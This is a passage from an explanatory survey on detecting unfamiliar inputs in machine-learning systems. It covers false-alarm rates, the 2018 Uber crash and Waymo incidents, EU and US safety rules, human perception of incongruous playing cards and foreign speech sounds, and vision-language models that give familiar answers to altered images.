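The right response also depends on why the input is unfamiliar. Hodge and colleagues describe a system's *operational design domain*, the conditions its developers intend it to work in. A Chinese traffic sign is outside this domain for a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training pictures for the network to learn it. Some changes, such as the growth of plants around a farm robot, are too gradual to show up in any single input, so a monitor also has to track trends.

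### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs and catches 60% of unfamiliar ones. The system raises 60 true alarms and 4,995 false ones (5% of the 99,900 familiar inputs). About 1.2% of the alarms are real, and 40 unfamiliar inputs get through.

The table shows how this percentage changes as unfamiliar inputs become more common. The detector, its AUROC and its FPR95 are the same in every row.

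| Unfamiliar inputs per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 4,995 | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,500 | 57% |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | 92% |

A benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images corresponds to the last row, but many deployed systems are probably closer to the first, where there are about 83 false alarms for each real one. People checking those alarms might well start to dismiss them.

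Whether 83 false alarms are too many depends on how bad each one is. If the fallback always prevents the harm, responding to every alarm is worthwhile when mishandling an unfamiliar input is more than 83 times as bad as an unnecessary fallback. That may be true for a medical scan, where the fallback takes a few minutes of a second doctor's time. It is less likely for a car that brakes hard, because unnecessary braking can cause a crash. A developer can therefore use two thresholds, with a mild response such as slowing down for moderately low scores and a drastic response only for very low scores.

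For half the alarms to be real without missing more unfamiliar inputs, the detector would have to accept 99.94% of familiar inputs. Alternatively, a second detector with the same error rates could check every alarm. If the two make independent errors, about 250 false alarms and 36 true ones remain, so 13% are real, but the system misses 64 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs. Two detectors that compute their scores from the same encoder are unlikely to make independent errors, so the gain would probably be smaller.

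### Predicting errors instead of unfamiliarity

A monitor that caught every unfamiliar input would still miss many wrong answers. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should reject inputs the model gets wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. One of their networks classified 94% of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as they brightened the pictures in three steps. A monitor that rejected every picture from the first step as unfamiliar would discard four right answers for every wrong one.

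Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, using the datasets' own labels. When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, every rejection was justified, because the classifier could not have named them correctly. But in most of these tests the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. In tests with distorted and adversarial images, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

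A detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss a far larger share of errors if such inputs were rare. Suppose the classifier in the 100,000-input example misclassifies 5% of familiar inputs. It then makes 4,995 errors on familiar inputs and 100 on unfamiliar ones, so a perfect detector would catch only 2% of all errors.

Which monitor ranks best also depends on what it is meant to detect. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got different rankings for detecting errors and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They recommend testing how well monitors detect errors, but including unfamiliar inputs in those tests, which researchers rarely do. They also recommend fitting monitors without the training examples that the classifier gets wrong, since those examples don't represent safe inputs. For one monitor, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections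 that were justified stayed at about 68%.

Unfamiliar inputs are still worth detecting when the model happens to get them right. Hodge and colleagues accept that a system may operate safely in unknown conditions, but the evidence for its safety covers only the conditions its developers planned for. An alarm can alert the operator that this evidence no longer applies.

A system can pursue both aims by using two scores. Low confidence would identify the dog half hidden under a blanket, and a distance or energy score might identify the aeroplane. The system could then ask for another photograph of the dog and send the aeroplane photograph to a person.

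### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running software from Uber's self-driving unit, with one employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents.

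Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, as this woman was doing.

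The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
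| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had been concerned that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. In emergencies, the software therefore held off braking for one second, about 19 metres of travel at the car's speed, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began.

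When that second ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could not prevent a collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software labeled the pedestrian "other" 5.2 seconds before impact, which was in effect a warning that it had not identified her. It then treated her as stationary, which was the less cautious assumption. A record of her positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, so the software could have predicted the collision without identifying her. A "none of these" class therefore makes a system safer only if the system treats the objects in it cautiously.

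Two backups might have prevented the crash, the human operator and the car's original Volvo emergency braking, but both also failed. The operator had looked down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up only about a second before impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The Volvo braking system was switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

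The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and made the software retain an object's past positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. The simulation is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases, because Uber already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

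### Waymo's requests for help

Waymo, a robotaxi company, operates cars with nobody in the driver's seat. In ambiguous situations, the software can request advice from a remote worker. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody was hurt.

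The uncertainty concerned a school bus, which is a familiar category for such a car. The software stopped the car and referred the question to a person, as a monitor should, but that person answered incorrectly. The Tempe operator had about a second after looking up, whereas the car in Austin was already stationary, so lack of time does not explain the wrong answer in the same way.

Earlier incidents with school buses had a different cause. Waymo told the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that cars which had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again because the software concluded that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces this to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo corrected the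 software in November 2025, but at least four more violations followed in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) explains that the inquiry concerns whether the correction worked.

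Handing over to people can also fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals. The cars are designed to treat these as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays added to congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

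Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help per hour. If the requests come at random times, about 17 workers are busy on average. If all the requests come in the same minute, answering them immediately takes 1,000 workers. The average alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to staffing when one event can make many inputs unfamiliar at once. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if remote workers treat each car separately.

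In another case, cars responded too weakly to a hazard. Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis in spring 2026 because they could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). An empty car had entered an impassable flooded stretch of road on 20 April. Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather the same day, Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reported. The tighter limits narrow the cars' operating domain, making them less likely to encounter the hazard.

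### What safety rules require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against attacks, including adversarial inputs.

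Article 15 does not mention inputs that are unfamiliar by accident or require a detector for them, but Recital 75, in the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when it encounters certain anomalies or operates outside set boundaries. Neither text specifies how many unfamiliar inputs a system may miss, so developers have to justify their own thresholds. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves such requirements to separate EU safety laws.

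In the United States, NHTSA's 2017 guidance on automated driving listed 12 safety elements, including the operational design domain, the detection of objects and events, and fallback to a safe state. The guidance was voluntary, and the NTSB found that it gave companies little specific information on how to achieve these goals. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars on public roads and set up a process for evaluating these reports (NHTSA letter, 2020). NHTSA can also act on safety defects once cars are on the road, as it did when it opened the inquiry into Waymo's school-bus correction.

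## How people assimilate the unfamiliar to familiar categories

A closed-set classifier that has only the categories "cat" and "dog" must assign a photograph of an aeroplane to one of them, whereas a person can answer "neither". But people sometimes identify an unfamiliar thing as an ordinary example of something they know, even when they are free to describe it however they like. The best-known evidence is a 1949 experiment with altered playing cards. Research on foreign speech sounds has since measured the effect in more detail by recording both which familiar category a listener chooses and how well the sound seems to fit it.

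### What counts as assimilation

*Assimilation* here means treating an item as an ordinary member of a familiar category when it fits no available category or breaks the rules of one. For example, hearts are always red in a standard pack of cards. Someone who sees a black three of hearts and calls it the three of spades has assimilated it.

Calling an unfamiliar breed of dog a dog is correct generalisation, not assimilation in this sense, because the category "dog" includes breeds the person has never seen.

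Assimilation is also different from *categorical perception*, the tendency to tell apart items from different categories easily and items from the same category with difficulty. *Discrimination of Multiple Coronal Stop Contrasts in Wubuy (Australia)* (Bundgaard-Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from speech. English listeners hear "d" whether a speaker's vocal cords start vibrating 30 milliseconds before the tongue releases the air or at the moment of release, and they have great difficulty telling the two sounds apart. In French, the second sound is a "t". An English listener who hears a French "t" as "d" has assimilated it, and categorical perception helps to explain why the mistake is hard to notice. But categorical perception also makes it hard to tell apart two ordinary English "d" sounds, which the listener identifies correctly.

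Linguists also use "assimilation" for a separate process in pronunciation, in which a speech sound changes because of its neighbours. For instance, "ten boys" often comes out as "tem boys" because the speaker's lips are already closing for the "b".

### Playing cards in the wrong colours

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, one to four of which were trick cards with suit and colour reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The students viewed the cards in a tachistoscope, a device that displays a picture for a brief, precisely timed period. Each card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds (ms), then three times for 30 ms, and so on up to 1,000 ms. After every exposure, the student reported everything they saw or thought they saw. Bruner and Postman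 counted a card as recognised once the student named it correctly twice in a row.

The students needed an average exposure of 28 ms to recognise normal cards and 114 ms to recognise trick cards. They had recognised every normal card by 350 ms, but still failed to recognise about 10% of the trick cards at 1,000 ms.

Students needed much less time to recognise a trick card once they had experience with them. Those whose first card was a trick card needed 360 ms on average. Students who had already recognised one trick card needed 230 ms, and those who had met two or three needed 84 ms.

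Practice at reading brief flashes could explain some of this improvement, and Bruner and Postman acknowledged that their design could not fully separate the two effects. They argued that practice was not the main cause, because students who had seen only normal cards beforehand needed 420 ms for their first trick card, which was no better than students with no practice.

Bruner and Postman sorted the students' answers to trick cards into four kinds of reaction. In a *dominance* reaction, the student reported a normal card. Some students called the red six of spades the six of spades, overlooking its colour, while others called it the six of hearts, overlooking its shape. This is assimilation as defined above, and 27 of the 28 students did it at least once. Only two students made comparable errors with normal cards. Of the 27, 19 favoured one feature, either colour or shape, more often than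 chance would explain.

In a *compromise* reaction, the student reported something between the real card and a normal one. Half of the students gave such answers to red trick cards, describing red spades and clubs as purple, brown or rusty black, or as black cards in red light.

*Disruption* was a loss of confidence about what was on the card, or even about whether it was a card. It affected 16 students, usually after several failed attempts to identify the card, and never occurred with normal cards. One student, shown a red spade for 300 ms, said "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!" Disruption was brief, making up about 4% of the answers before recognition on the cards where it occurred.

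Students sometimes recognized the trick card suddenly and exclaimed at their earlier answers. At other times they recognized it gradually, and a student might report a faint red tint that grew stronger with each exposure until they named a red spade.

### Replications and competing explanations

Bruner and Postman made the trick cards with poster paint, and their red came out slightly muddy. They painted the normal red cards the same way, but only 15% of students gave compromise answers to those, compared with 50% for the red trick cards. They concluded that the paint alone was unlikely to explain the compromises.

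Twenty years later, the Dutch researchers Kempen, Hermans and colleagues repeated the experiment with 28 new students and properly printed cards. *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception* reports as many dominance and disruption reactions as before, and the same effect of experience, but no clear compromise reactions. The only possible case was a student who reported black spades with a shade of red, but who described a normal red heart the same way. Many of the students who reported brownish spades in 1949 were therefore probably describing the paint accurately.

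Kempen and colleagues went further and argued that expectations affected only what the students answered when they were unsure, not what they saw. Their evidence was a companion experiment in which 30 students practised each nonsense syllable between 2 and 25 times. Half of the students then had to name a syllable flashed in the tachistoscope. They needed a flash of about 27 ms for syllables they had practised twice and 11 ms for those they had practised 25 times. The other half heard a syllable and had to say which of four flashes contained it. They needed flashes of about 7 ms, however often they had practised the syllable.

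A habit of guessing familiar syllables helps with naming but not with choosing between four flashes, so the result suggests that practice mainly affected the guessing. However, Kempen and colleagues acknowledged that the students could have picked the right flash after making out a single letter. They also did not try the four-flash method with playing cards, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about what students saw when they looked at a red spade.

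In 2011, Horner and Tung published a critical re-examination of the card experiment, which the historian of science Thomas Kuhn had used to illustrate how scientists can overlook findings that contradict their theories. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, records the outcome as mixed and quotes one sentence: "These findings are inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities."

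That sentence disputes the explanation, not necessarily the results. Bruner and Postman believed that people resist perceiving unexpected things for as long as they can. But people can be slow to recognize trick cards without any such resistance, because someone making their best guess from a blurred glimpse will also make dominance errors.

Suppose a flash lets a student see that a card is black, and the blurred shape of its symbols is 20 times as likely to come from a heart as from a spade. If the student expects 1,000 black spades for every black heart, a spade is still 50 times as likely, so "spade" is the sensible answer. After a few trick cards, the student may expect only four black spades for every black heart. After the same glimpse, a heart is now five times as likely as a spade. On this account, the threshold falls because the student has learned that trick cards are common.

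Good guessing less convincingly explains why some students were still wrong at long exposures. In six cases, a student named a normal card more than 50 times in a row, even as the exposures lengthened to a full second, and never recognised the trick card. Bruner and Postman suggested that people stick with an identification once it has a little support, and a spade's shape is similar enough to a heart's to provide some.

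A close replication reproduced the dominance reactions and the effect of experience, but not the compromise reactions. It is still unclear whether the students saw a normal card or only reported one. Either would count as assimilation here, since the student treats the trick card as normal either way.

### The Perceptual Assimilation Model

Adults hear the sounds of a foreign language partly through the categories of their own. A German speaker may hear the English word "think" as "sink" because German has no "th" sound. Some foreign sounds are much harder to tell apart than others, and the psychologist Catherine Best developed the *Perceptual Assimilation Model* to predict which. According to Best, Faber and Levitt, two foreign sounds should be harder to tell apart when listeners hear both as the same native sound than when they hear them as two different ones. If listeners hear both as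 the same sound, the difficulty depends on whether the two fit it equally well.

The model divides pairs of foreign sounds into six types. Most of the examples in the table come from *Perceptual assimilation of lexical tone* (Reid, Burnham and colleagues, 2014). The "head" and "had" example comes from *Discrimination of English Vowel Contrasts in Chinese Listeners* (Nam, 2025).

| Type | How listeners hear the two sounds | Predicted ability to tell them apart | Example |
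|---|---|---|---|
| Two-category | As two different native sounds | Excellent | Two consonants of Tigrinya, an Ethiopian language, that English listeners hear as "p" and "t" |
| Category-goodness | As the same native sound, but one fits it better | Moderate to good | Two Zulu consonants that English listeners hear as a good "k" and an odd "k" |
| Single-category | As the same native sound, with an equally good or poor fit | Poor | Two Zulu consonants that English listeners hear as "b" |
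| Uncategorised–categorised | One as a native sound, the other as no single native sound | Usually very good | The Australian English vowels in "nurse" and "goose", for Japanese listeners |
| Uncategorised–uncategorised | Neither as a single native sound | Poor to good, depending on how similar they are | The English vowels in "head" and "had", for Chinese listeners |
| Non-assimilable | Both as noises that are not speech | Depends on how different the noises are | Zulu clicks, for English listeners |

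"Assimilation" has a broader meaning in the model than in the definition above. A Chinese listener who hears an English "f" as a Chinese "f" has assimilated it in this broader sense, but has made no mistake, because Chinese also has an "f".

### Measuring category choice and fit

Researchers play the sounds one at a time to find out which type a pair belongs to. In *Examining the Effect of Assimilation Overlap on Discrimination of English and Persian*, Nam (2026) tested 35 Chinese students living in Seoul with syllables such as "pas" and "fas". After each syllable, the listener picked the most similar Chinese consonant from 23 options and gave a *goodness-of-fit rating* of the similarity, from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar). This method measures familiarity separately from category, which a classifier's confidence does not do.

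Researchers count a foreign sound as categorised if listeners choose the same native sound for it in at least a set share of their answers, usually 50% or 70%. By Nam's threshold of 70%, the listeners categorised English "v" as Chinese "w", which they chose 76% of the time with an average rating of 3.4. They did not categorise the "th" in "thin", because they chose "f" in half of their answers and "s" in 37%.

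A separate task measured how well the same listeners could tell two consonants apart. They heard three syllables and said whether the middle one began with the same consonant as the first or the third. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The matching syllables were always different recordings, so listeners could not succeed just by noticing an identical sound.

Nam also calculated how much the listeners' choices for the two consonants overlapped. For each Chinese consonant that they chose for both, Nam took the smaller of the two percentages, then added these up. The listeners heard English "d" as Chinese "d" 92.1% of the time and the "th" in "then" as Chinese "d" 19.3% of the time, which adds 19.3 points. They chose Chinese "z" 4.6% of the time for "d" and 38.2% for "th", which adds another 4.6. Three rarer choices bring the total to 27.1%.

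| Pair | Overlap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| English "t" and "s" | 1.1% | 87.8% |
| English "t" and "th" as in "thin" | 3.6% | 84.5% |
| English "p" and "f" | 3.9% | 82.3% |
| English "d" and "z" | 6.8% | 82.1% |
| English "b" and "v" | 16.1% | 75.3% |
| English "d" and "th" as in "then" | 27.1% | 68.6% |
| Persian "g" and "gh" | 66.4% | 58.3% |
| Persian "k" and "kh" | 71.4% | 55.8% |

The more the choices overlapped across the eight pairs, the worse the listeners did, without exception. But eight pairs are few, and the two hardest were both from Persian, while all the listeners knew at least some English. Comparing listeners on the same pair gives better evidence, because everyone heard the same sounds. For five of the eight pairs, listeners whose choices overlapped more were significantly worse at telling the consonants apart, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.53. Two other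 pairs had no such relation, and for "t" and "s" no individual listener's choices overlapped. The listeners' knowledge of Korean may also have influenced how they heard the consonants.

Researchers choose the threshold for categorising a sound, and choosing 50% rather than 70% can change a pair's type and what the model predicts. Listeners heard Persian "kh", which is similar to the "ch" in "loch", as Chinese "k" 65.7% of the time. Under Nam's 70% threshold, "kh" is uncategorised. Pairs with one uncategorised sound are usually easy to tell apart, although a newer version of the model predicts that overlap makes them harder. Under a 50% threshold, both Persian "k" and "kh" would count as Chinese "k". The model would then predict much more difficulty if the two fit about equally well, and their ratings were close (4.0 and 3.7). Listeners scored 55.8% at telling them apart, not far above guessing.

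Differences in fit can help people tell apart sounds that they assign to the same category. In Nam's earlier experiment, 32 Chinese listeners matched English vowels from a single speaker to Chinese vowels. Their choices overlapped by about 69% both for the vowels in "heed" and "hid" and for those in "hawed" and "hud". Yet they told "heed" from "hid" 77% of the time, and "hawed" from "hud" only 66% of the time. They had rated "heed" as a better match for its Chinese vowel than "hid" (4.0 against 3.1), whereas "hawed" and "hud" had almost equal ratings (3.6 and 3.5). This fits the model, but "heed" and "hid" may simply sound more different.

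Other results fit the model less well. Listeners got 80% right for "hayed" and "head" but 67% for "who'd" and "hood", though overlap was about the same for both pairs. Reid and colleagues tested the model on the tones of Thai, where a change in pitch can change a word's meaning. Its predictions held for Mandarin speakers, but Cantonese speakers were unexpectedly good at telling the high tone from the rising one, and English speakers' choices were too inconsistent to support any prediction.

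Listeners can struggle to tell two sounds apart without assimilating them to the same category, because some sounds are hard to distinguish even for people whose language uses both. Wubuy, an Indigenous Australian language, has four consonants that resemble "t". Bundgaard-Nielsen and colleagues found that native speakers, like English speakers, had trouble with pairs drawn from three of them. The team also describes an earlier experiment in which Danish speakers were better than English speakers at telling apart English "w" and "y", although Danish does not use that contrast. Researchers therefore need to know which categories listeners choose as well as how many pairs they get right.

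### Sounds that listeners do not hear as speech

Zulu has several click consonants unlike any in English. English listeners have no experience of clicks as speech, but they can tell Reid and colleagues' examples apart quite well. They describe them as noises such as a twig snapping or a cork popping. Avery and Best (1994), in *Hemispheric differences in the perception of Zulu click consonants*, mention an earlier suggestion that listeners do well because they hear the clicks as non-speech. If a click does not resemble any native consonant, the listener can attend to its sound instead of fitting it into the nearest speech category.

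English listeners can therefore be better at telling apart consonants very unlike their own, such as clicks, than consonants similar to their own, such as the two Zulu consonants that both sound like "b" to them. But the clicks may also be easy to tell apart simply because they are very different from each other.

A person who hears a click consonant as a snapping twig is still using a familiar category, but one from outside speech. Listeners know what twigs, corks and many other things sound like, whereas a cat-or-dog classifier has only its two categories.

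### Noticing a poor fit

When people assimilate an item to a familiar category, they don't always notice if it fits badly. The English listeners who hear one Zulu consonant as an odd "k" have noticed the poor fit, although "k" is still the closest category they have. A listener who hears both of the Zulu "b"-like consonants as ordinary examples of "b" hasn't noticed any poor fit.

In the card experiment, some students felt that something was wrong with a card before they could say what it was. Six noticed that the symbols were in the wrong position while still naming the wrong suit. On a normal card, the hearts in the top row point down and the spades point up, so a student who mistook red spades for hearts could see that they were upside down. Other students repeated the same wrong answer with no sign of doubt, including one who called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times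 in a row.

Telling two sounds apart is a different ability from noticing that either fits a native category badly. Two foreign consonants can be equally poor examples of the same native one, and a listener then finds both odd but cannot hear a difference between them. The model would class such a pair as single-category, along with pairs in which both consonants sound normal. Only the goodness-of-fit ratings can distinguish the two cases.

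Asking listeners to rate how well a sound fits can lead them to look for faults. Someone who gives a foreign "v" a 3 out of 5 in a laboratory might not notice anything odd about it in conversation. Unprompted reports avoid this problem but can miss things that people did notice. Nartker (2024) studied inattentional blindness, in which people fail to report an unexpected object because their attention is elsewhere. By including trials with no such object, the experiments showed that people tend to be cautious and say they noticed nothing, even when they may have been partly aware of something. The students who gave the same wrong answer dozens of times may likewise have had doubts they did not mention.

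People can also miss a word that doesn't fit the meaning of a sentence. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many don't notice that the ark was Noah's.

A person can notice that something is wrong and still not find the right answer. Bruner and Postman observed that a sense of wrongness often led students to give up a mistaken identification, but that it also often led to disruption. Of the six students who noticed that the symbols were in the wrong position, four later recognised the trick card and two never did.

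## Assimilation in language and vision models, compared with people

The students who called a red six of spades an ordinary card could have described it in any way they liked. Similarly, a *vision-language model*, which takes a picture and a question and writes an answer, has no fixed list of classes. Unlike the cat-or-dog classifier, it can answer that a dog has five legs. But when researchers in 2025 showed leading models pictures of animals with an extra leg, the models nearly always gave the usual number of legs.

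Such pictures, called *counterfactual images*, show a familiar thing with one defining feature changed. In other experiments, models of the same kind answered from the picture even when the question asked for general knowledge, so they don't always favor what is familiar. They are hard to compare with people because similar errors can have different causes, and most experiments test only people or only models.

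### Familiar things with one feature changed

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models correctly answered every question about 66 ordinary pictures, such as a puma or an Adidas logo. The researchers then made altered versions and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Average accuracy was 17.05%, and in 75.70% of cases the models gave the answer that fitted the familiar version.

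| Picture | Correct answers | Familiar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animal with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Car or shoe logo with an altered part | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Flag with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Chess starting position with a piece removed or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game board with a row or column added or removed | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusion | 50.9% | 49.1% |
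| Patterned grid with one odd cell | 22.4% | 43.5% |

The illusions raise the average because their questions were yes-or-no and half of the pictures were unaltered originals, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On the altered pictures alone, accuracy was 24%.

For the leg-counting task, an image generator added a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. Vo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the legs were clearly visible. Four of the five models miscounted the legs on every bird. The models did little better on yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across all seven kinds of picture, they answered 25% of these questions correctly, which is worse than guessing.

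Vo and colleagues invented the patterned grids, so the models could not have learned them in training. When one cell broke the pattern, 43.5% of the models' answers still fitted the surrounding cells. The rest of the picture, as well as stored knowledge, can therefore bias a model towards the expected answer.

Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy by 21 points, to 38%, and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Telling the models to rely only on what was visible raised accuracy by just 2 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 3.

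Some of the models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. On some of the questions, their accuracy rose to about 40% as this reasoning got longer, then fell. Vo and colleagues interpret the fall as overthinking. But the models determined how long to reason, and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, so the fall doesn't show that extra reasoning caused errors. Similarly, o4-mini had the option to crop and enlarge pictures. It did so for only 30% of questions and answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% overall.

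### Scores of newer models

GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, got 31% right. It counted chess pieces well (85%) but animal legs badly (5%). By October 2026, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had reached 83.6% on the benchmark, according to AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that tracks model scores. The very low scores of 2025 are therefore out of date for the best models.

Many other recent models are still much less accurate on altered pictures than on ordinary ones. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears. The models chose from four possible counts. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the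 highest score on altered pictures, 64.6%.

Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' written reasoning for these tests. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, so its absence explains little of the gap, at least for those models.

The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual number of parts for 64% to 67% of pictures with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of pictures with parts added. A model can detect an extra tail in the picture, whereas a missing leg leaves only a gap.

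In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) made the test harder by reminding models of the usual answer before asking about the picture. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones. Enlarged views of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Several open models did no better or did worse with them, so the small size of the detail alone does not explain those models' errors.

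### Pictures that override stored knowledge

Models answer questions about colour differently. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured pictures of everyday objects, turning a strawberry blue, for example. When asked questions such as "What color is this strawberry?", three small open models gave the colour in the picture 82% to 84% of the time. In most of their errors, the models confused similar shades, such as gold and orange.

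The models did much worse when the question was "What color are most strawberries?" They answered 84% to 87% of such questions correctly with an ordinary picture but only 38% to 47% with a recoloured one, because they often gave the colour in the picture. This is the reverse of the leg-counting error. The models had learned the usual answer and were asked for it, but the picture overrode it.

The same can happen with whole scenes. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave two open models sentences to complete, such as "The wolf is howling at the". Without a picture, both models favoured "moon". With a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, both favoured "sun". The researchers tested more than 400 such scenes, chosen because the models favoured the usual ending without a picture. With the picture, the models favoured the ending that fitted it about three quarters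 of the time, so the change came from the picture.

Results for counting and colour probably differ because more of the picture supports the colour answer. A blue strawberry is blue all over, so almost any part of it shows the answer. A five-legged dog differs from an ordinary dog only in one small area, and the model has to find and count every leg. Golovanevsky and colleagues also chose objects on white backgrounds, whereas Vo and colleagues' animals had natural backgrounds, which contributed to the errors.

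Some of Vo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The five models got 18% right on altered shoe logos but only 0.4% on car logos, which take up less of the picture. But size in pixels is not the main factor, since tripling the width and height of the pictures raised average accuracy by only 3 points.

Counting and colour differ only in how difficult they are for models. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, gave the same models five tasks, including counting legs and naming the colours of recoloured animals. Counting was the hardest, but the models also made errors on colour that they could avoid after seeing some examples.

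### Where the network settles the conflict

These models are transformers, which process the picture and the question in a series of layers. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the input, and a *feed-forward block*, which transforms the information at each position.

Golovanevsky and colleagues tracked how an answer forms by applying the model's final output step to earlier layers, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. When they asked about "this strawberry", the picture's colour usually had the higher probability by the middle layers. When they asked about "most strawberries", the usual colour gained probability in the middle and later layers, but the picture's colour often overtook it near the end.

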